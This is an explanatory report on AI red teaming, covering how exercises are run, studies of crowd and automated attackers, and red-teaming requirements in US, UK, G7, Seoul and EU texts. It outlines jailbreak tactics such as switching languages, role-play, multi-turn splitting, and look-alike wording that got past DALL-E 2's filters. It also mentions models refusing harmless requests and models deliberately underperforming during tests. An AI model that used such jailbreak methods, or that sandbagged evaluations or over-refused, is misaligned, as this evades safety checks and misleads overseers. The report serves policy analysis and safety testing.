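# Red teaming in AI governance: what policy documents ask for, what is done, and whether it makes AI systems safer

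## What red teaming is and how an exercise is run

Red teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail or do harm by acting as an adversary would, so that the people responsible for the system can deal with its flaws. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, or a product that contains one. A red team might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison or reveal another customer's data. Developers use their own staff, outside experts, paid members of the public, or a second AI model to carry out the attacks. Since 2023, red teaming has been among the safety measures that AI policy documents recommend most often.

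*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a table-top war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. The US military was using the name "red team" by the 1960s, when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems and report the weaknesses. After 2001 the US Army also began teaching officers a looser version, which is to challenge the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carries it out.

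In computer security, it is usually clear whether a tester has breached a system, for example by getting into the payroll file. When testers red team a language model, somebody has to decide which replies count as failures, and there is no agreed rule for deciding. Even instructions for a bomb, a standard test request, are open to dispute, since Feffer and colleagues point out that related information is on Wikipedia and in popular fiction. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming language models. Only five of those papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

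President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the term an official meaning in the United States. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It defined AI red teaming, in the wording that Feffer and colleagues quote in full, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, the testing "often" happens in a controlled environment and is "most often" done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods, so neither is required. The flaws range from discriminatory outputs to unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, observed that this definition reaches well beyond security and does not strictly require an attack. On that reading, a developer could claim to have red teamed a model by asking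 it a list of ordinary questions and looking for faults in the answers.

The EU AI Act uses the broader term "adversarial testing" for any testing under deliberate attack, including red teaming. In traditional security definitions, red teaming also requires someone to play the adversary, which distinguishes it from most other ways of examining an AI system.

### How it differs from other tests

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website. A general-purpose language model writes the answers. The assistant can look up a customer's prescriptions, and the chain has instructed it to discuss medicines but never to help anyone misuse them.

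A penetration tester would attack the computer system around the assistant, by trying to log in as another customer or to reach the prescription database, and would succeed by gaining access. A red team starts from a person with a motive, such as someone who wants opioids without a prescription, and maps the routes open to that person. Some routes go through the database, but the attacker may instead pose as a nurse and ask the assistant which branches check prescriptions least carefully.

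A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The chain could put a thousand questions about drug interactions to three candidate models and buy the one with the best score. Because the questions stay the same whatever the model answers, the scores are comparable, but the benchmark covers only what its makers thought of. A red teamer instead chooses each question based on the last reply. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024) that outside testers help most where no reliable benchmark exists yet and nobody knows the new system well enough to say what a good one would measure. Microsoft made the same distinction between benchmarks and red teaming after red teaming 100 AI products, according to Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*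 (2026).

An auditor compares the chain's conduct with a standard, checking, for example, whether a pharmacist reviewed the answers, as the chain had promised, and whether the chain stores health data lawfully. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from computer security that people who mistake a red team for an audit share less about the weaknesses they know of. People are less willing to help a team that has come to judge them than one that has come to find faults.

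With a bug bounty, the chain would promise money to any outsider who reports a flaw in the live assistant. It would not choose the testers or what they look at, and it would pay only for results. The boundary between bug bounties and red teaming is blurred, since Ahmad and colleagues count contests with prizes as one setting for red teaming.

The last related method is the uplift study, a trial that measures how much the assistant helps a novice. The experimenter recruits people without training in chemistry and gives half of them the assistant and the other half an ordinary search engine. Both groups do the same task, such as planning how to make a controlled drug, and experts mark the plans. A red team can show that the assistant produces dangerous text after a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Only an uplift study measures whether that text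 would help a beginner more than a search engine would. "Model evaluation" is the umbrella term for systematic tests of a model, including benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies.

### The steps of an exercise

OpenAI has invited outsiders to attack its models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues describe most of the stages of an exercise.

A red-teaming exercise begins with a threat model, a statement of who might do what harm with the system. Ahmad and colleagues ask, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, because they know the early test results and what the new model is likely to be good at. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For the image generator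 DALL-E 3, the focus was more on misleading pictures and bias in how the model depicts people.

The choice of testers depends on the threat model. For example, a biologist can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work, and a Hindi speaker can check whether the model will answer a request in Hindi that it refuses in English. OpenAI also considers testers' age, gender, education and where they live. Outsiders bring some independence, although the company picks them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers with their own research or business interests gain an early look at the product.

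The next decision is what testers can access. The developer can give them the model before it has any safeguards, a version with some of them, the finished product shortly before release, or the product the public already uses. Early access shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed, but a model at that stage is awkward to use and may not show its full ability, and the findings can be out of date by launch. Only the released product has every protection in place, including account monitoring, but by then any harm is reaching real users. The interface also matters, because programmatic access lets a tester send thousands of scripted prompts, while the consumer app is closer to what a real user would see.

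Instructions to testers usually describe the system, its known safeguards and the areas of concern, and explain how to write up a finding. OpenAI leaves them open-ended for exploratory work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that the instructions affect the results a good deal. The researchers took five instruction sheets from real exercises, including one from Anthropic and one from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. They adapted each sheet to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI model wrote 100 attacks under each version, and the researchers tried them on five target models, 22,500 attacks in all, holding everything but the instructions constant.

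Switching to a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for switching to a different target model. The kind of harm testers were told to look for therefore mattered nearly as much as which system they attacked. Attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time with instruction sheets that included worked examples and 14.4% with sheets that did not. The success rate was 15.1% with sheets that defined harm and 18.7% with sheets that did not. These last two comparisons are weaker evidence because there were only five sheets, and they may have differed in other ways. All the attackers were also language models, and people may respond to instructions differently. Still, a team that reports few problems in some area may have had instructions that focused on other areas.

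The attack can be as simple as a conversation. A tester asks for something forbidden and, if the model refuses, tries again in another language, as a scene in a play, or in harmless-looking pieces over several turns. Automated attacks work the same way. In the 2026 experiment's method, one model writes a prompt, the target replies, a third model scores the reply out of ten for harmfulness, and the first model rewrites the prompt in response.

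Someone then has to grade the replies. At OpenAI, staff check each example against the company's written policies. If no policy applies, they must write one or decide how the model should behave, so grading partly involves making rules. Researchers more often use automated graders. Wan and colleagues ran eight of them on the same set of replies. One reply, to a request for fake news, was an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, and two others passed it as parody. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful, so it depends on these judgments.

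For each finding, the report normally includes the prompt and the reply, the kind of risk, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for that rating. The public version is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. It contains much less than the report. Some of the omissions are justified, because publishing a working jailbreak would help people who want to use it.

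Whether an exercise makes a system safer depends on what the developer does after the report. Red teamers testing DALL-E 2 found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past the filters by naming innocent things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. With GPT-4o, which can speak, they found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, and OpenAI built a safeguard against this and a test for it.

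Developers can turn a human red-teaming exercise into a test that they can repeat on later versions quickly and with little effort. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts similar to the red teamers' own, and used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to check that the system refused the requests or rewrote them into acceptable ones. The result is in effect a new benchmark, and like other benchmarks it only checks for attacks that somebody has already found. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings become outdated as models change, and they want red teaming to come with risk thresholds set by someone outside the company. They are describing their own employer's work, and they illustrate it with successes.

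### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

The kind of team affects what an exercise can find. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues studied in 2024, hand-picked experts had few time limits, and two companies mentioned six or seven months of testing before release. Crowdsourced testers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and with so little time they focused on risks that were easy to find and left the harder ones alone. Experts test more deeply but have their own blind spots, and whoever selects them largely decides which risks get attention.

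The best-documented crowd exercise is an early one by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers and recorded 38,961 attacks. Each worker chatted with an assistant and tried, as instructed, to "make the AI behave badly". At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

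The workers did not know which of twelve models they were talking to. The models came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four types. The first was a plain language model. The second was given examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue at the start of each conversation. The third generated sixteen replies and showed the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of reply people prefer.

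Ganguli and colleagues found that the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. But this finding relies on scores from the same model that was used to reward the RLHF models in training. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any type. Red teaming also gave a different result from earlier benchmarks. The opening examples of good dialogue had made models noticeably less toxic on fixed test questions, but they made no discernible difference when people were trying to break the model.

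The exercise also showed the weaknesses of relying on crowdworkers. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and a few, who were paid by the task, reused a template that asked for insults beginning with different letters. Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write computer code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that a model would turn abusive when they asked it to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack missing from the crowd's data. Reviewers who reread 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Their agreement on the five-point scale was 0.32, where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. The researchers also could not be sure that the workers knew enough chemistry to tell a real drug recipe from a false one. However, they used the workers' choices between replies to train the scoring model, which they then used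 to make the safer versions that other workers attacked.

Automation makes it possible to run tests that most companies could not hire enough people to do by hand. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues at Amazon (2025) automated whole conversations in several languages. In languages other than English, they found up to 195% more safety flaws than the usual method, which uses a single prompt in English.

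The evidence is less clear on whether automated attackers are also better attackers. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of a public site, run by the security company Dreadnode, where people attack language models to solve hacking puzzles. Users who automated at least part of their attack solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Manual solvers were about five times as fast on some puzzles that called for a creative idea. The gap in success rates probably overstates what automation adds, because people who can write an attack script are likely to be stronger attackers anyway, and more than half of the "automated" cases also included manual work. The puzzles also had definite solutions, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was harmful.

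Researchers have usually kept people involved in red teaming because, they argue, automated attacks lack creativity and coverage. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) repeats this view. The argument weakens as models improve. In the 2026 experiment on instructions, a frontier model (one at or near the most capable level of its time) succeeded more often as an attacker than the small open model that had written the main set of attacks. Ahmad and colleagues observe that human testers also need more and more expertise to judge what the strongest models produce. Even in a fully automated exercise, a person writes the instructions.

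### The charge of security theater

Exercises vary so much at every step that "red teaming" may be too vague a requirement for a regulator to set. Feffer and colleagues studied this question in 2024 by examining six exercises that had public reports: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and on Claude 2, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

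The six exercises had little in common. One looked for risks to national security, and others for anything "harmful". Some ran for a single round, while others used the first round to decide what to test next. Three published specific examples of what they had found, and only Anthropic's crowd exercise released its full record. All six found problems, and none led to a decision against release. The developers described their remedies so loosely that Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the remedies had addressed the problems. Most of the flaws behind the jailbreaks that outside researchers reported also stayed open. In one exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT after a team showed that it could make the model reveal its training data. OpenAI made the change only after the team had published its findings, 90 days after its first warning.

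The researchers also sorted 104 papers by attack method and type of risk. They call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about whether the output is harmful, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if everyone agrees that a working system should never produce the output, as with leaked private data.

| Method | Dissentive | Consentive | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write and check the attacks | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
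| AI models help to write or check them | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| An algorithm alters a prompt until it works | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| The attack exploits a specific component or training step | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 69 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 104 |

Two thirds of the papers dealt only with dissentive risks. Feffer and colleagues think this share is too high, partly because efforts to suppress such outputs have produced models that refuse harmless requests, such as how to buy a can of Coke. The table separates the two types of risk too sharply. For example, Feffer and colleagues class phishing emails as something no system should ever write, but a company that trains its staff to recognise phishing needs samples.

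Practitioners shared some of these concerns. Feffer and colleagues read the public comments on red teaming that NIST, the US standards agency, had requested under the 2023 order. Companies with their own red teams wanted a clearer definition. Google complained that the term is "often used as a catch-all". OpenAI and Mozilla asked NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of the whole system around it. Industry and civil society disagreed about outside testers. Google wanted them only "where necessary and technologically feasible" and argued that many of the flaws they find need not become public. Mozilla called for independent testing, and the Center for AI Safety wanted testers who resemble the system's expected users.

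The paper offers a bank of questions instead of a standard. Before an exercise, the organisers should be able to say which version of the model they are testing, against which adversary, and how much risk they would accept. During it, they should know why each tester is on the team and whether the team has the time and computing power that a real attacker would have. Afterwards, they should report what the exercise cost, who may read the results, who must fix the problems, and how anyone will check that the fixes work. Feffer and colleagues left to later research whether the questions improve an exercise.

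They apply the charge of "security theater", a phrase for measures that reassure people without protecting them, only to the habit of offering red teaming, as public documents define it, as an answer to every worry about AI safety. They concede that companies may do more rigorous work than they disclose, and that in all six cases red teaming brought out harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Six exercises with public reports are enough to show that practice was inconsistent, but they provide little evidence of how well the unpublished ones worked.

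Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have narrowed red teaming to a search for flaws in a model that already exists. In the military tradition, they say, a red team questioned the whole plan, including whether to go ahead with it. They want red teams to work at seven stages of a system's life: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Lawyers, managers and ethicists would take part alongside the engineers. At the pharmacy chain, such a team would have met before anyone chose a model and asked whether customers needed a chatbot at all, who might come to rely on it too much, and what it must never be able to do.

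The proposal addresses a real gap, because some failures arise from how people use a system, and a tester alone with the model will not see them. However, Majumdar and colleagues report no trial of it, and they grant that methods from computer security may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically. The proposal also conflicts with the tighter definition that Feffer and colleagues, and many who wrote to NIST, want. It would be much harder for an inspector to verify that a company had seriously considered not building a product than to verify that it had attacked its model ten thousand times and kept the logs.

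## How red teaming came to be recommended

Governments began asking AI companies to red team their models in 2023, before anyone had settled what red teaming should include. In 2022, Anthropic had already had crowdworkers attack its models, OpenAI had invited outsiders to attack DALL-E 2, and DeepMind had used language models to attack its own model Gopher.

By the spring of 2023, many specialists thought that every leading developer should do the same. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what companies should do if they aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at AI labs, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits. All but one (98%) agreed that the labs "should commission external red teams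 before deploying powerful models".

This strong agreement came from a narrow group. The researchers chose the experts by their own judgement and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew. They also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. The statement on red teaming did not specify who would choose the team, how long it would have, or what the lab would do about its findings. A majority of respondents backed 49 of the 50 proposed practices, and six others, including outside audits of models, matched red teaming's 98%. The survey shows that red teaming was uncontroversial among these experts, but not that they preferred it to other measures.

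### Pledges, a public contest and an executive order

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, the first of which commits the companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". They would give particular attention to five areas: weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as discrimination. They would also draw on independent experts and publish the results of their adversarial testing.

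Most of the companies already ran internal red-teaming exercises, according to *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, a KTVZ news report from the time. All of them now also promised to let outside experts test their systems before release. But the text of the commitments sets no minimum for the testers' time or access. The commitments also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as PBS reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

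The July pledge applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that a new one had to exceed. A company well behind the leaders might therefore never have had to test a model. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a second version from September, set the threshold at each company's own best model instead. It also asked companies to consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Under both versions, a company could release a cheaper and weaker model without red teaming it, even if far more people would use it.

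Between the two versions, the White House backed the public exercise at DEF CON in Las Vegas, which it had announced in May. Mislove (2023), who worked in the White House science office, writes in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the office helped to design the challenges. Over two and a half days in August, participants attacked eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They had 50 minutes at a time and chose from 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number, or making the model get a sum wrong or claim to be a licensed therapist.

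The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of those conversations as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but the accepted conversations are about 42% of submissions, or 15% of all conversations. The number of submissions is also in doubt, because *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 1,000 submissions for each challenge, which would total over three times the organisers' figure.

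None of these rates measures how safe a particular product was. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints parts of the organisers' later report, which explains that some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. The published data did not show which company's model produced each reply. The report's most useful finding was that the attacks that worked best, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority on a subject, looked much like ordinary use. A user could therefore lead a model into a false answer without meaning to.

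Mislove concluded within weeks that the event had shown outside red teaming to be effective at identifying "novel AI risks", while noting that the analysis was unfinished. The event's design gives this claim little support. Friedler and colleagues, several of whom work at the research institute Data & Society, point out that the organisers had fixed the challenges in advance, so participants were not looking for unforeseen kinds of failure. Participants could still find new techniques, and one challenge asked for an attack that was not on the organisers' handout.

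Britain took up the idea while preparing to host an AI Safety Summit that November. In September RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held a workshop on red teaming to inform the government's thinking (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*). In October the government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a list of nine safety processes for companies to consider. Six of them, including red teaming, came from the July commitments. The government called the list "a potential menu" and told readers not to treat it as policy "that must be enacted".

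The British paper was nevertheless much more specific than the American pledges about what outside evaluators need. It says they should have enough time, a version of the model without its safeguards, and a secure way to fine-tune the model (train it further). Where possible, they should also be able to study every component of the finished product. The paper explains that a red team cannot find all the flaws in a system's defences if it is not allowed to examine some of those defences.

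The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from the same month, is also voluntary. It mentions red teaming as one example of a testing method and asks companies to publish the results. Its list of risks closely follows the White House's and repeats the remark that cyber capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". The G7 added other risks, such as threats to democratic values and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city. The shared wording suggests that the code includes red teaming partly because the G7 worked from the American text.

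President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further by making reporting a legal duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

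These companies had to give the government the results of red-team tests based on NIST guidance and describe what they had done to improve safety. NIST had 270 days to write the guidance. Until then, companies had to report the results of any red teaming they had already done in four areas: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of AI to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require companies to pass any tests or, under the interim rule, to run them.

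The next international text came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations agreed to it, including France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists red teaming "for severe and novel threats" among "current best practices". It also added a promise that each company would have a safety framework stating how much risk it considers intolerable. Companies would set these thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate".

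Calling red teaming a best practice overstated how settled its methods were. The White House text of July 2023 described model evaluation, including red teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry". In July 2024 NIST published a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI and, for comment, a draft on the misuse of powerful models, but these did not settle how red teaming should be done. At a workshop held that December by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), participants from government, universities and companies generally acknowledged that there were still no best practices for red teaming (CSET, 2025).

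President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting duty and removed its official definition of red teaming. The companies' July 2023 pledges did not depend on the order, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. An American order of 2026 also makes its review of models voluntary for companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

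### Why the idea spread

Red teaming was easy to promise because leading companies already did it. Schuett and colleagues describe a common route into law, in which companies try out a practice, others copy it, standards bodies write it down and legislators adopt it. Outside audits had the same 98% support in the survey as red teaming, but in the spring of 2023 OpenAI had only announced plans for them, while red teaming was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The July commitments mention red teaming but not audits. This one comparison cannot establish the cause, but it is consistent with governments asking for what companies could already deliver. According to KTVZ, White House officials acknowledged that companies had already acted on some of the commitments, but defended the list as a "bridge to regulation".

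Governments could also ask for red teaming without first agreeing on what counts as a safe model. A red team can start with a model and a general idea of harm, whereas a car crash test needs a set speed and a limit on injuries. The documents support this explanation well. Biden's order called for results months before NIST's guidance was due, and the British paper recommended testing although it acknowledged that many properties of models had no accepted test. But officials who receive the results have no agreed standard to compare them with.

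Red teaming was also attractive because it seemed to suit people with very different worries. Friedler and colleagues observed that calls for public oversight, privacy protection and even bans on AI had little in common as remedies, and that people saw red teaming as a possible "unifying method". At DEF CON, the same participants could try to get a model to reveal a credit card number or repeat a racial stereotype. But this breadth explains the enthusiasm of 2023 better than what governments went on to require. The order's definition of red teaming included discriminatory outputs, yet its interim reporting rule covered only the four security risks. In the Seoul text, the request for red teaming concerned severe threats, and social harms came under a separate promise about research.

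Red teaming also left the release decision to the developer. The policy documents differ on what should happen after a bad result, but none gives a government or outside tester the power to stop a launch.

| Text | Force | What should follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Voluntary | Not stated |
| White House, September 2023 | Voluntary | Not stated |
| UK government, October 2023 | Advice | The company has a process for responding and prepares to pause if necessary |
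| G7, October 2023 | Voluntary | The company takes "appropriate" steps to reduce the risk |
| Federal Register, October 2023 | Legal duty until January 2025 | The company tells the government the result and what it has done about it |
| AGORA, May 2024 | Voluntary | The company does not release the model if the risk stays above its own threshold |

The texts leave the decision with companies, but it is harder to show that companies supported red teaming for this reason. In the survey, lab staff were lukewarm about notifying a government before releasing a powerful model. They averaged 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.5 among academics, though the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. But lab staff supported the 50 practices overall more strongly than academics did, and most respondents from every sector wanted labs to pause training if they found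 sufficiently dangerous abilities. The survey did not ask respondents for their reasons, so this explanation of companies' support is an inference.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) offer a more critical explanation in *Security practices in AI development*. They argue that testing cannot guarantee that a language model is safe, because a chatbot has too many possible conversations to check. Even a simple computer program has too many possible paths to check them all, so testers have to judge its reliability from a sample. On this view, testing cannot prove as much as the public wants, and companies make their safety claims acceptable by visibly and routinely testing and repairing their models. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?*, similarly observe that companies cite red teaming as proof of responsibility while regulators count on it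 to prevent harm. Spelda and Stritecky's evidence includes public announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI, which show how the companies wanted people to see their work but not what persuaded officials.

### Early warnings about an undefined term

Some researchers had doubts from the start. A week after DEF CON, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) asked in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* whether the enthusiasm had gone too far. They also helped write the Data & Society brief with Friedler, which appeared that October and drew on interviews and on fieldwork at the conference. Nearly every conversation they followed among experts there came back to what AI red teaming includes and how to do it.

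Friedler and colleagues argue that red teaming suits failures that everyone can recognise, such as a leaked credit card number, better than contested ones such as unfairness. They also warn against treating an exercise as a seal of approval, since it covers only the attacks someone tried. They say red teaming does good only if a company commits staff and money to repairs beforehand and gives outsiders full access. They add that governments should combine it with impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation.

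That year, CSET warned in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* that without a shared definition of red teaming, a legal requirement to test would be "wide open for interpretation". At DEF CON, red teaming meant typing prompts into a chatbot, which leaves out attacks that steal the model or corrupt its training data, as well as AI systems that do not work with language. Google and NVIDIA had described exercises of their own that went well beyond prompts.

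The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, also acknowledged in 2023 "a lack of clarity on how to define 'AI red teaming'" (quoted in Feffer et al.).

The best reply also comes from CSET, whose 2025 account of the workshop says that some ambiguity is to be expected because AI red teaming is still a work in progress and terms from computer security do not fit AI systems perfectly. When CSET returned to DEF CON in 2024, it found somewhat more clarity but still had questions about how to do red teaming and what it could achieve (*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, 2024). A strict definition written in 2023 might have focused on the typed prompts that were then getting most of the attention.

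This is a good defence of the voluntary pledges, which were partly meant to let companies experiment. It is a weaker defence of a legal duty, because an official cannot enforce a requirement that almost any test would meet. Biden's order tried to deal with this by leaving the details to NIST, but Trump revoked the order before the field had agreed on a method. The British paper suggests that a government could act without a perfect definition. The government could require a company to give outside testers a set amount of time and a version of the model without safeguards, and an inspector could check whether the company had done so.

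## What European Union law requires

The EU AI Act, a law from 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives most of the detail, such as how long testers should have and when a developer must bring in outside testers. A developer that does not sign the Code must show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other way.

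### The duty in the AI Act

Article 55 of the Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, which are, broadly, the large-scale harms that the most advanced models make possible.

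Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, helps courts interpret this duty but does not create a separate one. Under the recital, testing should take place above all before a model first goes on the market, and either the developer's staff or independent outsiders may do it. Annex XI lists what the developer must document and give the authorities on request, including how it evaluated the model, the results and, where applicable, the arrangements for internal or external adversarial testing. The annex gives red teaming as an example of such testing.

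These provisions make testing compulsory but leave most of the details open. The Act does not define adversarial testing, set a minimum number of testers or days, or specify what result would count as a failure. The EU's rules for major banks, by contrast, prescribe a particular form of attack test. The Act refers to standardised protocols, but participants at CSET's workshop in December 2024 still saw no agreed best practices for red teaming.

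Article 55 places this duty on the model's developer. In the earlier pharmacy example, the company that trained the language model has to test it, while the chain that built an assistant on the model has no duty under the article. The developer should consider how customers are likely to use its model, but it cannot test attacks on the chain's prescription database, which it has never seen.

Separate rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, will apply to some companies that build on other developers' models. These rules require protection against attempts to manipulate the system. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The date for high-risk AI inside products that EU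 law already regulates is now 2 August 2028.

### Which tests the Code asks for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers the most capable models. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter's duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. Most of the developers concerned have signed the Code, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

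A signatory runs light checks throughout a model's life, at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of training. Before release it must also complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the assessment.

The developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks itself, including risks to fundamental rights. These other risks count only if they are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant effect across the EU market, so a chatbot that repeats a racial stereotype may well not qualify.

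Measure 3.2 of the Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art. Some of the testing must be open-ended so that testers can find behaviour nobody predicted. The measure lists red teaming only as an example method, alongside benchmarks, uplift studies, simulations and others. The Code mentions red teaming again as a way to find gaps in the security of a company's networks and buildings, but there too the company may use a substitute that achieves the same aim. A developer could therefore follow the Code without running an exercise that counts as red teaming in the Code's terms.

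The developer would still have to attack its own safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of how well they hold up "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals. How thorough these tests need to be depends on how much the developer relies on the safeguards to justify release. The strength of the filters matters less if the developer argues that its model knows too little virology to help anyone make a weapon. If the model does know enough, and only a filter keeps that knowledge from the public, the developer needs good evidence that the filter can withstand a determined attacker.

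The tests must also bring out what the model can really do, a process developers call elicitation. A tester who gives up after one refusal, or runs the model without the tools a customer would give it, will underestimate it. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms during a test.

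The Code also requires reproducible results. Benchmarks meet this requirement more easily than human attackers, who improvise. A developer can give the regulator its test data and code so that others can repeat the same attacks. It is harder to show that a second team, starting from scratch, would have found the same flaws.

### Who tests, and for how long

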